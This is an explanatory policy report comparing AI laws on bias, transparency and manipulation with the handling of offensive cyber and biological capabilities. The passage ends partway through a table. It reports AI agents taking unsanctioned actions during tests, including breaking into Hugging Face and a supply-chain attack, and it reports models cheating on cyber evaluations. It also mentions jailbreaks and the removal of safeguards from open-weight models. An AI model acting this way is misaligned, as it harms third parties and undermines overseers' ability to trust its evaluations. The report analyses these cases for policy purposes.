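# What AI laws and bills cover, and what they leave out: transparency, bias and explainability versus offensive capabilities

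## What do the key terms mean?

AI law consists of the statutes, regulations and official guidance that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. For years it dealt mostly with software that helps people decide whom to hire, lend to or accept as a tenant. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace many of the regulators' tools, such as audits and impact assessments, to those systems, which raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability wherever they are used. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought into wide use a different kind of system, in which one model could write code, summarise scientific papers and hold a conversation. Some of those skills are also useful for breaking into a hospital's network or growing a pathogen.

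Critics say that AI law regulates transparency, bias, explainability and manipulation but leaves alone the systems that could help an attacker. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes this argument in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, an essay published in The Regulatory Review after the Paris AI Action Summit of 2025. He sorts dangers by whether AI lets people do something that nobody could do before, or that only states and other rich organisations could do. AI-designed pathogens and software that finds and attacks flaws unaided meet that test, whereas deepfakes and discrimination are old problems that AI makes worse and that existing law can handle with modest changes. Frazier argues that legislatures have focused on labels for AI-made media, discrimination, privacy and disclosure, and that the new threats remain "largely unaddressed".

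Frazier's essay combines a claim about what existing laws contain with a claim about what lawmakers should prioritize. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the statutes, though the essay gives no count of laws. Reading them can't settle the second. Frazier also objects specifically to the lack of *targeted* rules, so an old criminal law against hacking would not rebut the objection, even if it made the gap less dangerous.

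### Transparency, explainability, bias and manipulation

A transparency duty is a legal duty to disclose something to users, the public or a regulator. For example, a company may have to tell callers that a machine is answering the phone, or a developer may have to show a regulator how well its model performs on tests of hacking skill. The second example complicates the charge that AI laws cover transparency but leave out offensive capabilities, because one rule can address both.

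Explainability means being able to give a person understandable reasons for an AI system's output or decision. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it rejected a loan application because of a short credit history and two missed payments. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, distinguishes explainability from two related terms. Transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. European usage is looser. The ethics guidelines summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, a passage from the preamble to the EU AI Act (the European Union's general AI law of 2024), treat explainability as part of transparency. Two people counting "transparency" provisions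 in the same texts may therefore get different totals.

Bias is a systematic skew in what a system produces. It becomes discrimination when it disadvantages people because of their sex, race, disability or another legally protected trait. An insurer's pricing model can charge an ethnic minority more without receiving data on ethnicity, because postcode correlates with ethnicity. NIST points out that nobody has to intend the result.

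Manipulation means influencing people in ways that undermine their ability to make a free and informed choice. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, cites the European Commission's example of an AI toy that keeps a child playing by urging ever riskier challenges. An accurate advertisement that openly appeals to the emotions is ordinary persuasion.

### Offensive capability, and what laws call "cybersecurity"

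Offensive capability is an AI system's ability to give material help in attacking computer networks or in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, whether a person directs it or it acts by itself. For example, a model has offensive capability if it can write working code to take over an unpatched mail server, but not if it can only explain in general terms why anthrax is dangerous, since an encyclopedia offers as much. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, another passage from the AI Act's preamble, similarly refers to "offensive cyber capabilities" and to ways models could lower the barriers to CBRN weapons.

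Other writers draw the boundary differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes persuasion, political strategy and self-proliferation in its category of "dangerous capabilities", along with weapons and cyber-offence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, groups lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives with cyberattacks and CBRN. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, classes manipulation as a form of malicious use and covers it in the same chapter as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which puts a topic that lawmakers supposedly favour alongside topics they supposedly neglect.

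Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to harm others. It differs from an attack on the AI system itself, which is often what "cybersecurity" refers to in laws. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write ransomware and locks a hospital's patient records is using AI maliciously. A vandal who slips doctored scans into the training data of the hospital's diagnostic model is attacking an AI system. The cybersecurity provisions in the European Commission's *Article 15* cover attacks on AI systems, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and breaches of confidentiality. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) likewise interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements as a demand that AI withstand disruption. A search of statutes for the word "cybersecurity" will find many rules like this, which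 protect AI systems from attack but don't stop those systems from helping criminals.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Even the guidance on thwarting attacks is for organisations that might be attacked, and does not cover what a developer's model may do.

The categories overlap in places. Jailbreaking a model (using a prompt that gets it past its safeguards) and stealing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are both attacks on the AI system, and either can also be the first step in malicious use. An AI agent can also use offensive capabilities without a malicious user, for example by breaking into a server because that is the quickest way to finish a harmless task it was given.

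### Rules on uses and rules on models

A use-based rule applies because of what someone does with an AI system. A law on AI in hiring, for example, applies whether the employer uses a small statistical program or the largest model on the market. A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its score on a test of hacking skill. The developer must comply with a model-based rule regardless of how its customers use the model.

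Use-based rules work poorly against attackers. Someone who writes ransomware is harder to locate than an employer, has less reason to obey the law, and will not file an impact assessment. To act before an attack, a legislature has to regulate the developer or whoever controls the other things an attacker needs, but the developer often has no particular use in mind. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

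Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer use-based rules in most cases. They argue that the same model can write children's stories and draft contracts, so a rule that has to fit every use will be broad and shallow. Rules about technique also encourage evasion. When EU legislation on genetically modified crops singled out recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to inducing mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky. But Wang and colleagues allow an exception where a use-based rule is impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Their examples include the creation of bioweapons with AI, so they accept model-based rules for the danger that the charge is about.

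The most common trigger for such a rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one arithmetic step on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. Thresholds count the total over the whole training run, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means a chip's operations per second. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and a regulator can check it. Capabilities show up only in testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk.

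A computation threshold measures danger only indirectly. Wang and colleagues observe that it can cover a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little computing power to build. It also becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the threshold adjustable, as the AI Act does by letting the European Commission change it. The Act's threshold also only creates a presumption about what a model can do.

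The meanings of "frontier model" and "systemic risk" vary between texts. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, but each statute sets its own test. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a warning from the EU body that monitors financial stability, uses no compute figure. Its test is whether a general-purpose model can materially affect offensive or defensive cyber operations. The meaning of "systemic risk" varies more. In the AI Act, it means large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause, which can include help with weapons. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means the effects of widespread deployment, such as disruption of the labour market.

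### What binds and what does not

The documents that people loosely call "AI regulation" differ a great deal in force.

| Instrument | What it is | Must a company obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | A statute, or a regulation that an authority issues under one | Yes, once its duties take effect |
| Bill | A proposal before a legislature | No, unless it becomes law |
| Executive order | A US president's instruction to federal agencies | Usually not directly; agencies act on it, and a later president can revoke it |
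| Code of practice | A detailed account of how to meet certain duties | Signing is usually voluntary, though any underlying law still binds |
| Voluntary commitment | A company's own promise | Generally no, and the company can rewrite it |

Official guidelines explain how a regulator interprets the law. They are similar to codes of practice, and *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the two together. Recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but impose no duties themselves. *Recital 110* therefore shows that EU lawmakers had offensive capabilities in mind, but not that they did anything about them.

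Much of what developers do about dangerous models began as voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025, and describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law. Research on policy documents can also mix enacted law with proposals. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed both together, so they describe their results as a measure of attention.

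### Four questions for every instrument

A law can mention bioweapons and still do little about them. Four questions bring out how much it does.

An AI law or bill may cover the developer, the business that uses the system, or only developers above some size or compute threshold. The duties it imposes also vary. Publishing a safety plan is a lighter duty than following one, and following one is lighter than proving to a regulator that a model is safe.

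The power to block a model is the legal authority to forbid, delay, restrict or withdraw it, as opposed to imposing a fine afterwards. When an authority can act matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies.

Common exemptions cover the armed forces, researchers, small firms and internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company without public release. In the United States, preemption can have a similar effect. When a federal law overrides state law, companies no longer have to meet the state's requirements, even if Congress has not replaced them.

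### Three invented systems

Three imaginary products make it easier to compare the answers.

The hiring tool ranks job applicants from their CVs, and its maker trained it on a large employer's past decisions. All three kinds of bias that NIST distinguishes could affect hiring. If the employer long passed over women, the records reflect this (systemic bias). If the records contain few disabled applicants, the scores for disabled people will be unreliable (statistical bias). A busy recruiter may trust a score of 83 over a good interview (human-cognitive bias). Rejected applicants might never learn that software had ranked them, or why it ranked them low. The tool can seriously damage people's lives, but it would not help anyone attack a network or build a weapon.

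The general-purpose model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train. It answers questions, drafts letters and writes software, and it can find flaws in other people's software and exploit them. An exploit is a technique for turning a flaw into unauthorised access or disruption. Software makers often have about 90 days to repair a flaw before its discoverer makes it public, and the European Systemic Risk Board warns that defenders lose this kind of lead time when a model can produce a working exploit in minutes or hours. A bank with too many urgent repairs at once would have to choose between staying exposed and installing patches it had not properly tested, which can cause outages. A paying customer or a thief with a copy of the weights could use the model to cause harm, or the model could cause it while doing some other task. Defenders can use the same skill to find the flaws first. An employer could also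 use this model to sort CVs, and it could then go wrong in all the same ways as the hiring tool.

Training the protein-design model took 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of what the general-purpose model took. On ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, that would last about 28 hours, against 35 days for the general-purpose model. The protein-design model is a biological AI model, meaning one trained mainly on biological data, in this case protein sequences. It proposes new proteins for medicines and industrial enzymes, and it cannot hold a conversation or write an email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some biological AI models as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks in biology, but a statute can define the term differently.

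The protein-design model poses a narrower and possibly graver risk. A skilled biologist could use it to design a more harmful toxin, or to alter a pathogen so that existing vaccines protect less well. Wang and colleagues distinguish two biological dangers, AI that lets non-experts make weapons and AI that helps create pathogens deadlier than any now known. The protein-design model mainly poses the second. It would also help with only part of an attack. Someone would still have to turn the design into living or chemical material, test it and spread it, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill that the model does not supply.

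## How much can AI now help an attacker?

Real models can already attack other people's software, as the invented general-purpose model does. In government tests, the best models take over small, poorly defended networks from start to finish, and state-backed hackers and other attackers have used AI against real targets. The evidence that AI helps attackers with biology is weaker. Models now give good advice about laboratory work, but in the largest public trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices with only the internet.

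Wang and colleagues distinguish two dangers, which biosecurity researchers call raising the floor (AI lets more people attack) and raising the ceiling (AI makes the worst attack worse). These terms also suit cyberattacks. Most of the published evidence is about raising the floor.

### Breaking into computer networks

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test of Anthropic's model. In the simpler kind, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

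The harder kind is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

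These figures were out of date a month later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes the systems that run industrial equipment and which the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. By August, four publicly released closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) had completed it, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank those two models, and the test will soon be too easy to separate the strongest ones.

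AISI also estimates how fast these skills are growing by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that it completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Its estimate the previous November had been 8 months, or nearly threefold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

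The exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show where its limit is. The doubling time before Mythos is fairly stable, though, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out of the calculation. AISI also capped how much text a model could process per task to keep results comparable over the years, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

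However, the simulated networks have no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their builders deliberately included a route for the attacker. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is.

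### How quickly the skill spreads

A skill that exists only in a closed model is easier to control, because the developer can watch for misuse and ban users. Open-weight models lack this control, and they are not far behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and although DeepSeek occasionally refused requests, it complied when the testers asked again.

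The open models are also cheap. A full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. For comparison, the attack in "The Last Ones" would take a human expert half a working week.

The newest open-weight model in these tests, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. CAISI and AISI also tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.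 Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

AISI warns that the 4-to-7-month gap does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, defenders will have months to prepare, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

### Attacks on real targets

Attackers were using AI well before these tests. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. The attackers had the AI carry out the intrusions as well as advise on them, and they succeeded in a small number of cases.

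Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use of AI was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure describes what known attackers did with AI, but it can't show how common such attackers are or how many would have managed without it.

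Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic says that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. This is a strong claim about how little skill an attacker needs, and it comes from a company describing its own product. Anthropic also said that it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. A developer can see only its own customers' activity, so such reports leave out anyone running an open-weight model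 on a private machine.

Some attacks have had no malicious user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described the incident the following month. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this more often than the company's earlier models. A law that prohibits people from misusing AI would not cover these cases.

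Defenders gain from the same skills. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to look for set-up mistakes in their own research platform. They fixed several, including a previously unknown one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. It is hard to say how far this offsets the help to attackers. A large organisation with a security team can search its own systems before attackers do, but a small clinic with old software and no such team probably won't.

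### Weaknesses in cryptography

The best evidence that AI is expanding what is possible in cyberattacks came on 5 December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, patching one program would not remove them, and users have to move to different cryptography. The companies say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods based on different mathematics.

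Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods and that they plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. The secrecy makes sense, but it prevents outsiders from judging how practical an attack would be. As far as the public record shows, nobody had found these weaknesses before, so the case fits Frazier's first category, in which AI makes possible something that nobody previously could do. But Frazier is worried about attackers, and here developers found the weaknesses and warned defenders. Both companies point out that laboratories outside the US are also doing research.

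The models involved were also unreleased, so a law that applies only once a company puts a model on the market would not have covered the testing.

### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, the gap between good answers and successful work is much wider. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether a beginner could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench.

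*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were given the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, without human guidance, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

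So few people finished that the trial's margin of error runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The partial results favour AI somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range again includes no effect. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

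Bad advice from the AI helps explain why participants in the trial failed, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviews the chat transcripts and notebooks. Some people had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", protects the public. In one task, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggests that most failed for lack of skill. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often on the AI's advice. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

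This weakens the trial as evidence about current models, but it doesn't show that skill no longer matters. Seventeen of those 29 people had a workable plan and still failed. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with late-2026 models, so the effect of the better advice is still unknown.

Other studies are more worrying. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet, though a feasible plan is still some way short of a virus. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* (December 2025). *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory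 skills, so attackers' inexperience is weak protection. If so, the trial's low completion rate is less reassuring than it looks, because people can learn basic skills without AI.

### Why developers tightened their safeguards

Developers have acted without waiting for proof. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons. A month later OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach the "high" risk level of its safety framework, meaning the models could give novices real help they would not otherwise have had. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* records both.

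By early 2026 the worry had moved beyond novices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This does not establish that the model would help them, but it does mean that a developer with full access to its own model could not produce the evidence a regulator would want.

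Anthropic's September 2026 report then described real cases. Five case studies involved research that could have served medicine or weapons, and the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. Anthropic's own wording is more cautious, and it is hard to judge intentions from a chat log. The people in these cases were researchers, though, and trials with novices show little about how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory skills.

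### What biological AI models add

The hypothetical protein-design model could raise the ceiling on how much harm an attacker can do, but until recently such a tool was of little use to non-specialists. RAND, a US research organisation, notes that using biological tools for complex work generally takes deep expertise, and that AI agents able to run software may reduce the expertise needed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites a study in which agents built their own chain of biological models and used it to design working nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins). That was useful medical research, but a general-purpose model that can operate specialist tools also makes the most harmful uses possible for more people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that none of this requires AI to advance biology.

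AI agents are already good at parts of the work an attacker would need to do. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented, computer-based steps in assembling viral DNA, but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. If that pattern holds, AI is currently better at spreading known methods than at inventing new ones. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 includes tests for inventive ability, such as whether the model can predict unpublished experimental results and invent new methods in computational biology (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

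The specialised tools have improved less. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) found "steady, incremental progress" in spring 2026. Developers can leave dangerous data out of a biological model's training. In October 2026, AISI found that this works and does little damage to the model's other abilities, but that further training by a user may undo it.

There is much less public evidence on chemistry. The best-known result is that a drug-discovery model, when set to look for harmful compounds, can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, repeats the figure and adds that quite a few scientists think current safeguards against AI-designed weapons are good enough. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon, like turning a protein design into one, still takes much more work.

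### Would terrorists use it?

Terrorists will not necessarily use a capability they have access to. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will adopt AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It ranks propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Laws on manipulation and labelling come closer to covering these uses than laws on weapons do.

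In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues suppose that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI has happened, and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to it. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Unlike most warnings in this field, the predictions are falsifiable, but they concern the form an attack would take, not how likely one is.

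## What do the rules on bias, explanation, disclosure and manipulation require?

AI systems were already doing damage when lawmakers began drafting rules for them, though none could yet take over a network or talk a novice through cell culture. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used in Florida's courts had marked 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with less than a quarter of the white ones, though the score's maker disputed the analysis. Two years later Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

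Companies, governments and international bodies responded with statements of principle, including guidelines from an EU expert group and the OECD in 2019 and a UNESCO recommendation in 2021. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 such documents for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Transparency appears in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, and avoiding harm in 60. Some of those 60 name cyberwarfare or malicious hacking, so the danger was known. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had also warned that AI would make attacks cheaper. But that was a forecast, whereas the complaints about hiring, credit and policing concerned software already affecting people.

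Lawmakers also had older law to build on. US lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and US employment law has long treated a neutral-looking test as discrimination if it screens out one group without good reason. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Extending such rules to AI mostly meant making companies produce evidence that courts and regulators already knew how to use. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Parliament and the member states added one later.

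### What the EU bans outright

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned practices including social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and reading people's emotions at work or school. It also bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases. The list of banned practices does not mention hacking or weapons. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

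The main ban on manipulation applies only if a regulator proves four things. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their aim or effect must be to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion ban, which protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, also requires harm but does not require a deceptive technique.

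Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the most effective AI persuasion mostly falls outside this wording. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to donate by arguing well for a charity involves no deception and usually causes no significant harm.

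*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) came closer to testing the banned conduct. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The open version is probably lawful, since people who know a chatbot is arguing a case can still make up their own minds. The covert version looks more like deception, but a regulator would struggle to show that it materially distorted anyone's behaviour, let alone that a slightly different opinion on economic policy is significant harm.

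The ban can still be useful, because neither experiment covers fraud or a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm, where harm is much easier to prove. A small shift could also matter in a close election if a company caused it in a hundred million users, but a test that requires significant harm is poorly suited to small effects on many people.

The ban may also apply to some cyberattacks. Intruders often get into a network by deceiving an employee, and an AI system that does the deceiving arguably meets all four conditions. But a fine under the AI Act is unlikely to deter the criminal who runs it.

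### Two new bans that depend on what a system can do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, such as "nudifier" apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Council and the Parliament added both during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

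A provider breaks these rules by selling a system meant for making such images. The text that the European Union adopted also covers a system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second test applies regardless of what the provider intended. The regulation's preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

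Developers use the same methods to stop models from helping with malware and pathogens. EU lawmakers therefore know how to write an enforceable rule about a dangerous capability, and have put one in the Act's list of bans, but only for sexual images. Cyberattacks would be harder to cover this way because a classifier can usually recognise a prohibited image, whereas the same exploit is useful to both a criminal and the security team trying to fix the flaw.

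### High-risk systems and the right to an explanation

Most of the Act's rules on bias and explanation apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. The others, including the hiring tool, are meant for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control.

The hiring tool's maker would have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, including whether the employer's past decisions favoured men, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The maker must also manage the tool's risks throughout its life, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give employers usable instructions. The design must let a person oversee the tool and ignore or reverse its output. The Act mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. The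 employer must assign trained people to this oversight and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

A company can't easily tell whether its AI tool disadvantages disabled applicants unless it knows who is disabled, but the GDPR restricts the use of such sensitive data. The Omnibus extends an existing exception to makers and users of other AI systems, allowing them to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do this only where it is strictly necessary and artificial or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the exception does not require anyone to look for bias.

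Article 86 gives a right to an explanation. If an employer rejects someone based on the hiring tool's output, the applicant can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful account of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III, but only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

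EU data protection law already gives people a similar right over fully automated decisions. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

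### What the Omnibus postponed

Few of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start, and changed the timetable as follows.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, including manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on systems that make intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
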